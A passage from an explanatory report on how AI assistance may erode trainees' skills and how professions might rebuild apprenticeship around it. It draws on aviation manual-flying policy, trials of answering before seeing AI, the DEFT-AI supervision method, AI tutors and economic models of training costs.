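The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began by encouraging hand flying in general terms in *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommended that pilots occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly whole flights, when the captain judged conditions suitable.

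The 2017 alert also advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The FAA (2022) repeated this advice. The medical proposal for a quota of unaided cases therefore goes further than the American regulator it takes as a model. Aviation has encouraged this kind of practice for more than a decade, but its experience still doesn't show how much would be enough in a hospital.

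European regulators are more cautious about practising with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), notes that the American guidance allows extensive manual flying in normal operations, but the bulletin asks airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. Pilots can also practise in simulators, where the EU requires 48 hours every three years, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI*.

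Advice alone did not ensure that pilots practised flying by hand. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined nine airlines and found that two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA had not checked whether pilots had flown by hand more often since its 2013 alert.

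### Where the comparison with pilots fails

Airline pilots learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings depend on this early mastery and may not hold if training changes. Their study is therefore evidence about how people lose skills they have already learned, and we can infer little from it about a first-year lawyer who has never read a whole lease.

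Aviation's training practices are more relevant to her. The FAA tells airlines to develop manual flying from the start of training, as the foundation for other technical flying skills. Airbus devoted the first A350 simulator session to manual flying and introduced automation afterward. These policies support teaching the unaided skill first, but they are not experimental evidence.

Autopilot failures are also easier to notice than errors in AI text. An autopilot works within known limits, and typically disengages or sounds an alert when it reaches them. Fluent AI text gives no such signal, as *Flight rules for clinical AI* acknowledges. Flight crews do sometimes miss problems. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 set up the automatic throttle wrongly, failed to notice that it wasn't maintaining their speed, and crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. But Casner's pilots all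 noticed that the faulty altimeter was behaving oddly, and had other altimeters to compare it with. A lawyer who reads "none" in a lease summary has no second reading beside it that shows a different answer.

Pilots practise mainly so that they can take over, but a checker first has to notice that taking over is necessary. Practice with AI switched off could therefore prepare a doctor well for a computer failure but much less well for catching a plausible wrong diagnosis.

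### Skills that fade unnoticed

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

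The researchers concluded that people need to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but need to practise cognitive skills more often, however well they first learned them. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) reports that later research found the same pattern, with skills fading more when a task demands more mental and less physical effort. Reading contracts and diagnosing patients are almost entirely mental work, so an occasional day without AI may not be enough to maintain those skills. But the pilots' mental work was largely remembering steps and keeping track of them. A lawyer's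 sense of what an ordinary lease looks like may last longer, though results from pilots after four months without flying can't show how long.

Macnamara and colleagues also argue that people who use AI may not notice that their skills have declined. A surgeon returning from six months' leave expects to be rusty, but one who operates successfully every day with an AI assistant may not ask how well she would choose a technique or find her way through the anatomy without it.

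Trainees may also think they understand an explanation more deeply than they do, or that they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the AI offered. They may take the AI to be objective and overlook its biases.

This is a theory, and in 2024 Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. Aviation provides some support. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores on basic manual manoeuvres still fell below the FAA's standard. So an AI-off session may be worthwhile even if it teaches little, because it shows people what they can no longer do.

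### Should beginners have AI at all?

The evidence for keeping AI from beginners comes mostly from schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom could use unrestricted GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the others in practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI.

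AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked through fraction problems alone or with ChatGPT, which was unavailable for some of the problems. AI help reduced both persistence and independent performance. But participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than a trainee whose work a senior will read.

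A newer experiment suggests, by contrast, that access to AI can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed half of the groups to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been given access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead.

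How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Most of the AI users had it explain things, and they kept their advantage. The gains faded among those who had it write the essay, although only 9% of users did this, and they chose to rather than being assigned to. A complete ban would therefore stop trainees from using AI in a way that may help them learn. A more limited rule could let a first-year lawyer ask AI what an assignment clause is, but not have it summarise the lease she is working on.

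The threshold for lifting the ban is also hard to set because expertise is uneven, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes. A resident who can diagnose chest pain unaided may still be a beginner with rashes, so a single examination would let her use AI too early for rashes or too late for chest pain. Separate thresholds for each kind of work would fit better, but someone would have to write and mark many more tests.

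None of these experiments followed trainees through a period without AI and then tested how well they caught AI errors. The experiments do suggest that early access can harm learning when AI does the exercise, but they don't show that beginners should have no AI at all.

### Answering before the AI does

Researchers have tested the attempt-first rule more directly than the other schemes, but mainly for its effect on the immediate decision. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while others had to record their own first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

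Radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers, and they found the AI less useful. Recording an answer first did not make them slower. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so the group that saw its answers immediately performed better, but only slightly, because it also accepted some of the AI's errors.

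Earlier experiments with non-experts had mixed results. Answering first improved predictions slightly in one experiment cited by Fogliato and colleagues, made no detectable difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in a third. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's recommendation. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the recommendation did, but there was a trade-off between how well people performed and how much they liked the system. The methods were also most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought, who may have the least need for them.

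Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult an AI system before or after working on difficult written cases. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The overall difference in final scores could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

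In the trial, doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI system. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers still influenced its analysis. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should let the AI finish its analysis before giving it the trainee's answer.

A short time limit can reverse the effect of starting without AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to reach a decision from conflicting documents and justify it in an essay. People who started alone wrote better essays than those who had AI from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse essays when they had ten.

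There is less evidence on learning. In the 30-minute condition, people who had AI from the start remembered less of the documents, which suggests that working alone first helps people absorb the material. Zhi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which AI explanations of mathematics problems improved later test scores most when people had tried the problems first. This fits the wider evidence that people learn from committing to an answer and then seeing it corrected. But remembering documents and solving mathematics problems differ from finding faults, and none of these trials tested how months of answering first would affect a trainee.

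### Does the patient or client lose out?

Switching off AI that is more accurate than the doctor can harm patients. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of complex written kidney cases without AI and 57.5% with it. The model alone reached 77.1%. If the same gap held for real patients, doctors working without AI would leave the right diagnosis off their list for about 20 more patients in every hundred. Ordinary cases are easier, so the usual loss should be smaller, but a hospital would struggle to justify even a small loss as training.

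The best reply is to have the trainee work in parallel. She diagnoses the patient or summarises the lease without AI, while a colleague does the same work with it, and the patient or client gets the AI-assisted result. Comparing the two results gives her feedback. A senior colleague has to settle any differences, or the trainee would learn the AI's mistakes.

This works well for X-rays, contracts and written diagnoses, which two people can do separately. It is harder when the work happens only once, as in a colonoscopy. In that case, a supervisor could watch the AI's markings on a second screen and speak up before the doctor finished. In an emergency, the trainee should use whatever works best.

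An attempt-first rule largely avoids the problem because the AI's answer still arrives before the decision. The nephrology trial is somewhat reassuring, since doctors rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. But the veterinary radiologists seldom revised anything, so a trainee may also keep a wrong answer after seeing the correct one from the AI.

### When time runs short

People avoid unaided work when mistakes count against them. A pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told government auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during the evaluations. Even in Everett and colleagues' trial, where someone ran each session, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure.

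The ten-minute essays in Zhi and colleagues' experiment suggest that a trainee who abandons the rule under pressure may be making a sensible choice. A firm can program its software to withhold the AI's answer until she has saved her own, but the software can't make her try. If her deadlines only leave enough time for work done with AI from the start, she will type a guess and move on. The firm has to allow time for the attempts, and a senior has to read some of them.

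### Does unaided work teach people to find faults?

If the first-year lawyer had followed an attempt-first rule with the lease, she would have searched for "change of control", found nothing, and written "none". The AI's summary would have matched her answer, and she would have approved it with more confidence than before. Comparing answers exposes an error only when the two answers differ, and a novice may well make the same mistake as the AI.

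Practice with AI switched off could still have helped her if it had come earlier and someone had corrected her work. If she had summarized another lease herself, a partner reviewing her summary could have shown her the definition that counts a sale of shares as a transfer. She might then have looked for a similar definition in this lease. Such practice mostly teaches her about leases, which a checker needs to know, but it doesn't make her look for errors in a finished summary.

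The airline results are another reason for doubt, because pilots who had practised instrument failures handled new ones no better. A firm that wants to train checkers should therefore vary the AI-off cases and also have trainees practise on faulty AI output. It is unknown whether AI-off sessions add anything to practice on faulty output.

### What one session in ten would cost

Suppose the first-year lawyer works 1,600 hours a year in four-hour sessions, and her firm switches AI off for one session in ten. In those 40 sessions, or 160 hours, she could summarise 80 leases herself at two hours each. That is a fifth of the 400 she would once have done. But if she would have learned from only about 100 of those, 80 varied leases, with her summaries corrected, could replace most of that useful practice.

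The cost depends on how much faster she works with AI and on whether the firm uses what she produces without it. If it does, the firm loses only the time that AI would have saved:

hours lost = AI-off hours × (1 − 1 ÷ speed with AI relative to speed without it)

| Speed with AI | Hours lost if the firm uses her unaided work | Hours lost if she works in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 32 | 160 |
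| Twice as fast | 80 | 160 |
| Eight times as fast | 140 | 160 |

Working in parallel takes the full 160 hours, or 10% of her year, because someone else produces the version that the client receives. If a partner spends 15 minutes correcting each session's work, that adds ten hours of the partner's time. The better the AI, the smaller the difference between the two columns, so a firm with a very fast system loses little extra time by protecting its clients.

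The attempt-first rule also takes extra time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first spent 688 seconds on each case, while those who saw the AI first spent 631. Excluding doctors who did not follow the instructions raises the answer-first figure to 723 seconds. The rule added roughly 9% to 15% to the time per case, about as much as one parallel session in ten, although the smaller difference could be due to chance.

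That estimate applies to work where a person can form an answer in a few minutes. Summarising a whole lease before seeing the AI's version would take the lawyer two hours and use up most of the time the AI saves. She could instead answer only the two or three questions that matter most to the client, such as whether the landlord can object to a sale, and then open the AI's summary.

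## Can apprenticeship be rebuilt around AI?

Robotic surgery deprived surgical trainees of much of their practice several years before ChatGPT appeared. Matt Beane, who teaches technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes this in *Shadow Learning* (2018). He spent two years comparing robotic surgery with traditional open surgery at five hospitals and watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours, according to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). He then interviewed senior surgeons and trainees at 13 more teaching hospitals.

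In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands. A trainee can start by holding tissue out of the way and do more of the cutting and stitching as she improves. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control the instruments from a console. MIT Technology Review's *Robot surgeons are stealing training opportunities from young doctors* explains that this made many of the trainee's old jobs unnecessary. Surgeons could still hand over the controls, but they no longer had to. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

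A minority of trainees became competent anyway, by unofficial means that Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early, and their general training suffered. They practised away from patients, for example on simulators. They also operated near the limit of their ability, with little of the expert supervision that hospital policy required. Nobody punished them, but the profession ended up with overly specialised surgeons and fewer experts relative to demand.

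Beane's study can't show that these habits made trainees more skilled, because those who sought out extra practice may have been the most able to begin with. The usual way of training worked well in open surgery but poorly with the robot, and this contrast is more convincing.

These trainees lost their practice because their seniors stopped needing help, even though the robot made no decisions. The same can happen in a law firm when a partner can get forty lease summaries from an AI system in a morning. Beane's *Learning to Work with Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes similar workarounds among police officers and analysts of company mergers.

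Open surgery gave trainees real tasks that became harder as they improved, a senior beside them to correct mistakes, and a growing share of responsibility for the patient. The shadow learners found hard tasks but often had no senior to correct their mistakes. A redesigned apprenticeship has to provide all three elements deliberately, because seniors who can manage without a trainee will no longer provide them as a by-product of their own work.

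### Questioning a trainee about an AI answer

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin's review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* proposes providing the correction through DEFT-AI, a structured conversation between a senior doctor and a trainee who has used AI on a case. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI. A summary by HealthManagement, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, describes what the senior doctor does at each step.

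An invented case from Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, shows how this could work. A medical student examines a 52-year-old woman with chest pain. The pain is sharp, changes with position and returns when the student presses on the chest. The electrocardiogram is normal and the patient has no worrying risk factors, so the student wants to send her home and have a cardiologist see her later. But an AI tool in the hospital's records system rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission for repeated blood tests. A senior using DEFT-AI might proceed as follows:

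1. Diagnosis: the senior asks what the student thought before seeing the AI's rating, and whether it changed her mind. She says that the pain seemed to come from the chest wall, but now she isn't sure. If she had used a chatbot, the senior would also ask what she had typed.
2. Evidence: the senior asks what supports her view and what counts against it. Tenderness makes a heart problem less likely but doesn't rule one out, and neither does a single normal electrocardiogram. The senior then asks what the AI tool knew. It had processed the complaint "chest pain", so it may not have used the student's examination at all.
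3. Feedback: the student says what she would do differently. She might realise that she had not considered testing for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The senior tells her what else she missed and what she did well.
4. Teaching: the senior draws a lesson for other cases, such as finding out which facts went into a risk score before accepting or rejecting it.
5. Recommendation: the senior decides whether the student should keep using AI in such cases. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, add the question of whether she needs direct or indirect supervision when she does.

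Heslin doesn't reveal whether the student or the tool was right, and points out that they can disagree without either having made an error. That is realistic, but it leaves the student with only her senior's opinion. She would learn more if someone also told her a few weeks later what had been wrong with the patient.

These questions can expose an error that the attempt-first rule would miss, such as the wrong "none" in the lease summary. If a partner had asked the first-year lawyer how she checked it, she would have said that she searched for "change of control", and a partner who knew to look in the definitions would have realized what she had left out. The questions therefore rely on the skills of people who trained before AI, just as the plants Bainbridge described relied on operators who had trained before automation.

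Seniors may also know less about AI than their trainees do, which Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* calls an "inversion of expertise". The review advises seniors to admit this and learn alongside their trainees. That seems workable, since the partner in the lease example needs to understand leases more than she needs to understand language models.

Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for doctors who teach in hospitals, shortens the method to three questions: what the trainee asked the AI, how she verified the answer, and how it changed her thinking. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* suggests also asking why she consulted AI at all and what she might have left out of the prompt.

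In Canada, student guidance from the UBC Faculty of Medicine (2026) turns DEFT-AI into a check that students do themselves. They state their own possible diagnoses before using AI, then ask themselves whether they could defend the result aloud to a supervisor. This takes no senior staff time, but it removes the person most likely to notice what the student doesn't know. Nobody seems to have run a trial of DEFT-AI in any of these forms. Heslin proposes a similar four-step method and says its effects still need evaluation.

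### Mentors who run out of time

DEFT-AI assumes that a senior is available to ask the questions. Google Summer of Code, a programme that introduces newcomers to open-source software, shows how AI can use up a senior's time. Software projects assign each newcomer a volunteer mentor. Newcomers receive a stipend, and some later return as mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) screened the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

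Mentors had always judged newcomers' understanding by their code. With AI, code that works may reveal little about the person who submitted it. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant didn't know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply. A mentor also described 5,000-line submissions that contributors expected mentors to review within two days.

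Mentors therefore spent more time checking and less time teaching. AI helped somewhat, for example by giving contributors a quick first review, but one mentor found that it caught syntax errors and missed errors that took knowledge of the project to spot. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up. When a mentor leaves, the programme also loses the future mentors that person would have trained.

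Mentors on projects that banned AI-written code had to work out whether a person had written each submission, which they found close to impossible. When a project allowed AI on condition that contributors understood their work, mentors could ask contributors why they had done it this way and how they had checked it. These questions, which are much the same as those in DEFT-AI, let a mentor enforce the rule and teach at the same time. Given the AI-generated reply, mentors should probably ask them in a live conversation, not in writing.

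Xing and colleagues propose that organisations consider their mentors' capacity when setting AI rules. An organisation would budget hours for mentoring, accept only as many newcomers as its mentors can teach, and limit how many submissions each newcomer can have open. If mentors were still overloaded, it would accept fewer newcomers the following year.

This would protect mentors' time but not reward them for using it well. To credit a senior developer for mentoring, a company would have to count it as part of her job and reduce her other targets to match. Without that, an assigned mentor has good reason to approve a junior's code quickly and return to her own work. The idea is sensible, but no scheme that credits seniors for mentoring juniors who use AI seems to have published results.

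Seniors may be able to train juniors with some of the material they already write for AI. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers at Microsoft were writing down standards and background knowledge to guide AI agents. A junior could study the same documents, much as new nurses took a course based on what experienced nurses had noticed.

Xing and colleagues interviewed only Summer of Code mentors and did not measure what newcomers learned. A mailing list may also attract people with complaints. The study is good evidence that AI can make mentoring harder, but it doesn't show which kind of mentoring produces better checkers.

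### AI tools that teach

If seniors lack time, an AI tool might do some of the teaching. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the school trial where students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 17% lower in an exam. Another group used a version called GPT Tutor, and a third had only textbooks and notes. The trial covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions at a large high school in Turkey in 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

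For GPT Tutor, the researchers gave GPT-4 the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, explains that they told it to offer hints one at a time without giving the whole answer. Students with this tutor did 127% better on the practice problems than those without AI, a much larger gain than ordinary GPT-4 gave. In the exam, they did about as well as students who had never had AI. The hints therefore largely removed the harm, but the students learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

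A law firm would find this design hard to copy in live work, where nobody has prepared the correct answer. It could use such a tutor with archived leases whose summaries a partner has already checked.

Newer teaching tools have had more encouraging results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers tools that university teachers built for their own courses, including one that explains errors in Python code without writing the graded work. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, human tutors supervised an AI tutor's messages. Students with the supervised AI tutor were 5.5 percentage points more likely to apply what they had learned to a new topic than students with human tutors alone, although the true difference could be from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The human tutors still had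 to step in when the AI kept asking questions after a student had lost patience.

Several programming tools withhold the answer in a similar way. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a coach that gives a general hint first, then more specific ones, and never writes code. Students got at most 15 minutes and 25 hints per session, then had to write a short reflection. The pilot had only 33 students, too few to show much about whether these limits help.

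*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three versions of an assistant with 54 learners. One version had no restrictions, another taught without supplying complete solutions, and the third did the same but also let learners run and debug code. Learners who used the third version gained the most, whether they started with low or high scores. The groups had fewer than 20 people each, but the result fits the Trio trial, where people who encountered more errors did better on debugging questions.

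These tools are for students doing exercises, but *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes one for developers at work. The prototype, SHIELD, runs beside a coding agent and receives a record of the agent's reasons, alternatives and confidence for each change. It compares the ideas involved with a map of what the developer seems to know. If it detects a likely gap, it queues a question that she can answer whenever she likes. A poor answer leads to a short lesson and another question to check whether she has learned it.

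In their example, an agent changes how a program retries a failed message, so that the waits between attempts grow longer and vary randomly. SHIELD then asks the developer to explain the point of the change. (One reason for the random variation is to stop many programs from retrying at the same moment.)

The faulty payment function discussed earlier also waited longer after each failure, and SHIELD might teach a junior why that is good practice. It would be less likely to ask why the payment key has to stay the same, because its lessons come from the agent's reasoning, and an agent that understood the reason would probably not have written the bug. Such tools can teach what an AI system gets right, but they may teach nothing about its mistakes, or may teach the mistakes themselves. Mehra and colleagues at Accenture have shown SHIELD to coworkers and plan to test it on users.

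Some evidence comes from medical trainees, but it is thin. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with AI assistance scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With about four people per group, the trial was too small to show that the AI was as good as the expert. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* combined 12 trials of simulated clinical training. AI-assisted training was better for surgical procedures, but made no reliable difference to assessment and diagnosis, which are closer to a checker's work.

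### People who learned from AI answers

People can sometimes learn even when AI gives them the answer. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people learned from an AI tool that rewrote their work. In one experiment, 2,238 people had a lesson on five principles of good professional writing. Some then practised improving a cover letter with the tool, some practised alone, and the rest did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another poorly written letter without AI.

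The people who practised with AI spent less time and effort practising than those who practised alone, yet wrote better letters afterwards, by 0.38 SD. They were still 0.41 SD ahead a day later. In a second experiment, practice with AI also beat feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, by 0.20 SD. But independent readers were equally likely to offer an interview to people in either group.

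A further experiment suggests why this worked. People who only looked at a letter revised by the AI improved as much as those who used the tool. Research on worked examples would predict this for novices who see good work after learning the principles behind it. The result also challenges the view that trainees have to struggle to learn, and is a reason to show them excellent AI drafts as well as faulty ones.

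The test resembled a checker's job in that people had to improve a flawed text without AI. But they knew the letter was poor, and anyone who remembered the five principles could see its faults on the page. A wrong "none" in a lease summary can't be spotted from the writing alone. The AI tool also followed the principles that the raters used to score the letters, so its examples were nearly ideal for this test.

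Workers can also learn from AI suggestions over several months. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with larger gains for newer and less skilled workers.

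The assistant's occasional outages provided a rough test of how workers performed without it. Workers who had used it for only a month were not much faster during outages than before they had it. After three months, they were faster even without its suggestions. The improvement appeared among workers who had often followed the suggestions, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work, but it has weaknesses. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. The estimated time saved was larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%), which learning alone can hardly explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured only speed during outages, not whether workers solved the customer's problem.

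Customer support suits this kind of learning because a worker who tries a suggested reply sees within a minute how the customer responds, whereas a lawyer who accepts a suggested lease summary may wait years to find out whether it was accurate. The support workers who followed the AI most also seem to have learned most. That makes sense when its suggestions are usually good, but a checker has to learn when not to follow them.

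### Who has been tested, and on what?

None of these redesigns seems to have been tested on whether people become better at catching AI errors. The evidence so far, and the senior time each one needs, is as follows:

| Redesign | Evidence from people at work | Error-catching test | Senior time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior questions the trainee (DEFT-AI) | No trial | None | About three minutes per case, plus checking the case |
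| An assigned mentor | Interviews with 15 mentors and administrators | None | 20–30% more review for AI-assisted code, by one mentor's estimate |
| An AI tutor that gives hints | Mostly students | None | Preparing correct answers, and sometimes supervising the tutor |
| An AI assistant that suggests answers | Customer-support workers | None | Little |

Ordinary teaching about AI may not fill the gap. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* reports that students in a study by Waldock and colleagues identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, even after specific training. Depending on how many answers were wrong, that may be little better than guessing.

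*From authoring to editing* proposes an exercise to teach and test error-catching. A trainee sees a simulated patient while AI software writes the note, then finds and corrects the note's omissions, inventions and other mistakes, and receives a score. She has an advantage over many checkers because she heard the conversation, but a hospital could still use the exercise to compare trainees whose seniors regularly question them about AI with trainees whose seniors don't.

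The three minutes per case in Ochsner's slides cover only the conversation. If a partner questioned the first-year lawyer about 400 AI summaries a year, the conversations would take 20 hours. But the partner would also have to compare each summary with the lease to tell whether it is right. If that took another ten minutes per summary, the total would be about 87 hours. Questioning her about one summary in four, without telling her in advance which ones, would take about 22 hours and still give her a reason to check them all.

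## Who would pay for the training, and is it worth paying for?

A partner who questions a first-year lawyer about her AI summaries could be billing a client instead, and practice cases and sessions without AI also take up paid hours. Firms have always had costs like these, but they used to recover much of the money from the trainee's own work, because even a slow junior produced useful lease summaries.

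### The old bargain

In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the economist Luis Rayo explains that apprentices have paid for training by working for a while for less than their output is worth, because they can't afford to pay up front and experts can't rely on their promises to pay later. AI now does the basic work almost for free, so in Rayo's words "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

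Harker (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, thinks juniors' work was never worth much. *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* points out that partners often had to redo a first-year associate's documents. On this view, firms knowingly paid to train future partners, and the juniors' work covered only part of the cost. In either case, the firm's share of the cost grows when that work loses value.

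This can happen quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the firm pays the first-year lawyer $120,000 a year, spends another $80,000 on supervision and overheads, and gets 1,600 hours of routine work from her. It won't value an hour of that work at more than it would pay to get the same summaries from an AI system and have them checked.

| Price of an hour's routine work | Value of her 1,600 hours | Firm's gain or loss on her that year |
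|---|---|---|
| $130 (before AI) | $208,000 | +$8,000 |
| $100 | $160,000 | −$40,000 |
| $65 | $104,000 | −$96,000 |
| $13 | $20,800 | −$179,200 |

She is as good at her job in the last row as in the first. At $65 an hour, three years of training cost the firm $288,000. If she then spends ten years earning the firm $60,000 a year more than she costs it, the training brings in $600,000 and is well worth the money.

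The firm may still refuse to pay for her training. If there is a 60% chance that a rival hires her as soon as she qualifies, the firm can expect only $240,000 back. A managing partner who looks three years past her qualification will count a return of only $180,000, even if she is certain to stay. The risk of losing trained people is real. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study in which young engineers who worked near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, but other employers were also more likely to hire them away.

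The trainee could pay for the training herself by accepting a lower salary, since she would keep the skill if she changed jobs. But for the firm to break even at $65 an hour, her salary would have to fall from $120,000 to $24,000.

### Zhang's model: a floor under junior pay

*The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) models this last difficulty. Each firm has a fixed amount of routine work, which juniors or a machine can do. Seniors come only from juniors who have done routine work under supervision. Before AI, training was a free by-product of the work. Once the machine costs less than a junior, the cost of training is the extra a firm pays to hire the junior instead.

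If junior pay can fall far enough, the profession mostly survives. As seniors become scarcer, their pay rises, which makes graduates willing to accept lower pay while they train. Poaching and short-sighted managers then do little damage, because graduates care about their own futures even if their firms don't.

The problem arises when junior pay can't fall that far, because graduates need money to live on, minimum-wage laws limit unpaid work, and banks don't accept future skill as security for a loan. The firm then has to finance the training, and it underinvests for the two reasons in the example. Rising senior pay keeps some training worthwhile, so seniors don't disappear, but their number can shrink so much that the economy ends up worse off than if AI had never arrived. The best outcome in the model is still to adopt AI and train fewer people than before, so a fall in junior hiring isn't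 by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, are more hopeful that firms will pay for training. AI reduces what a beginner can contribute, but it may also raise what a fully trained person can do with its help. In their model, an apprenticeship is certain to stay at least as profitable as it was before AI if a trained person using AI produces more than about 2.72 times (the constant e) as much value as AI alone. If AI alone produced work worth $100,000 a year, the threshold would be about $272,000. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the apprenticeship.

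### Ide's model: the same jobs under worse teachers

In Ide's model, a profession can lose expertise even if every junior keeps a job. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and a novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works beside. Each expert's project contains N routine tasks. Machines do I of these tasks and novices do the rest, so each working expert trains N − I novices.

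The best experts therefore pass their skill on to several novices each. If AI takes over more tasks, these experts need fewer novices. Those they no longer take on train with less skilled experts, learn less, and later become weaker teachers themselves. These novices can't pay the best experts to train them, because they have no savings and their wages can't fall below zero.

Suppose AI takes over Δ additional tasks. After t periods, output compared with what it would otherwise have been is:

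output ratio = (m ÷ h)^Δ × (1 − Δ ÷ (N − I))^(θ(t + 1) − 1)

Here m ÷ h is how productive a machine is compared with a novice, and θ measures how common exceptional experts are. Ide illustrates the mechanism with values that are not estimates: m ÷ h is 2, N − I is 1.7, Δ is 0.5 and θ is 0.5. Output immediately rises by 68%. After two periods it is still 19% higher than it would otherwise have been, but after three it is slightly lower, because growth has slowed from about 30% per period to about 10%. Ide's discount rate suits periods of roughly ten years, so with these values the harm would outweigh the gain only after about thirty years.

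The result can also reverse if AI saves the best experts enough supervision time that they take on more projects and train more novices than before. New kinds of work for juniors would help too. In an extension of the model, automating tasks that taught nothing does no harm. Those tasks would include drafting the hundreds of uncorrected leases from one template.

Both economists assume that people become experts mainly by working alongside experts, which is close to Cline's claim that checkers have to learn by drafting. If case banks and supervised reviewing can teach part of the skill, the loss is smaller than in either model. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the size of the loss depends on how much of a profession's expertise comes from practice rather than theory. The paper predicts that trainees will move from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice" in simulations, which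 AI could also make much cheaper.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

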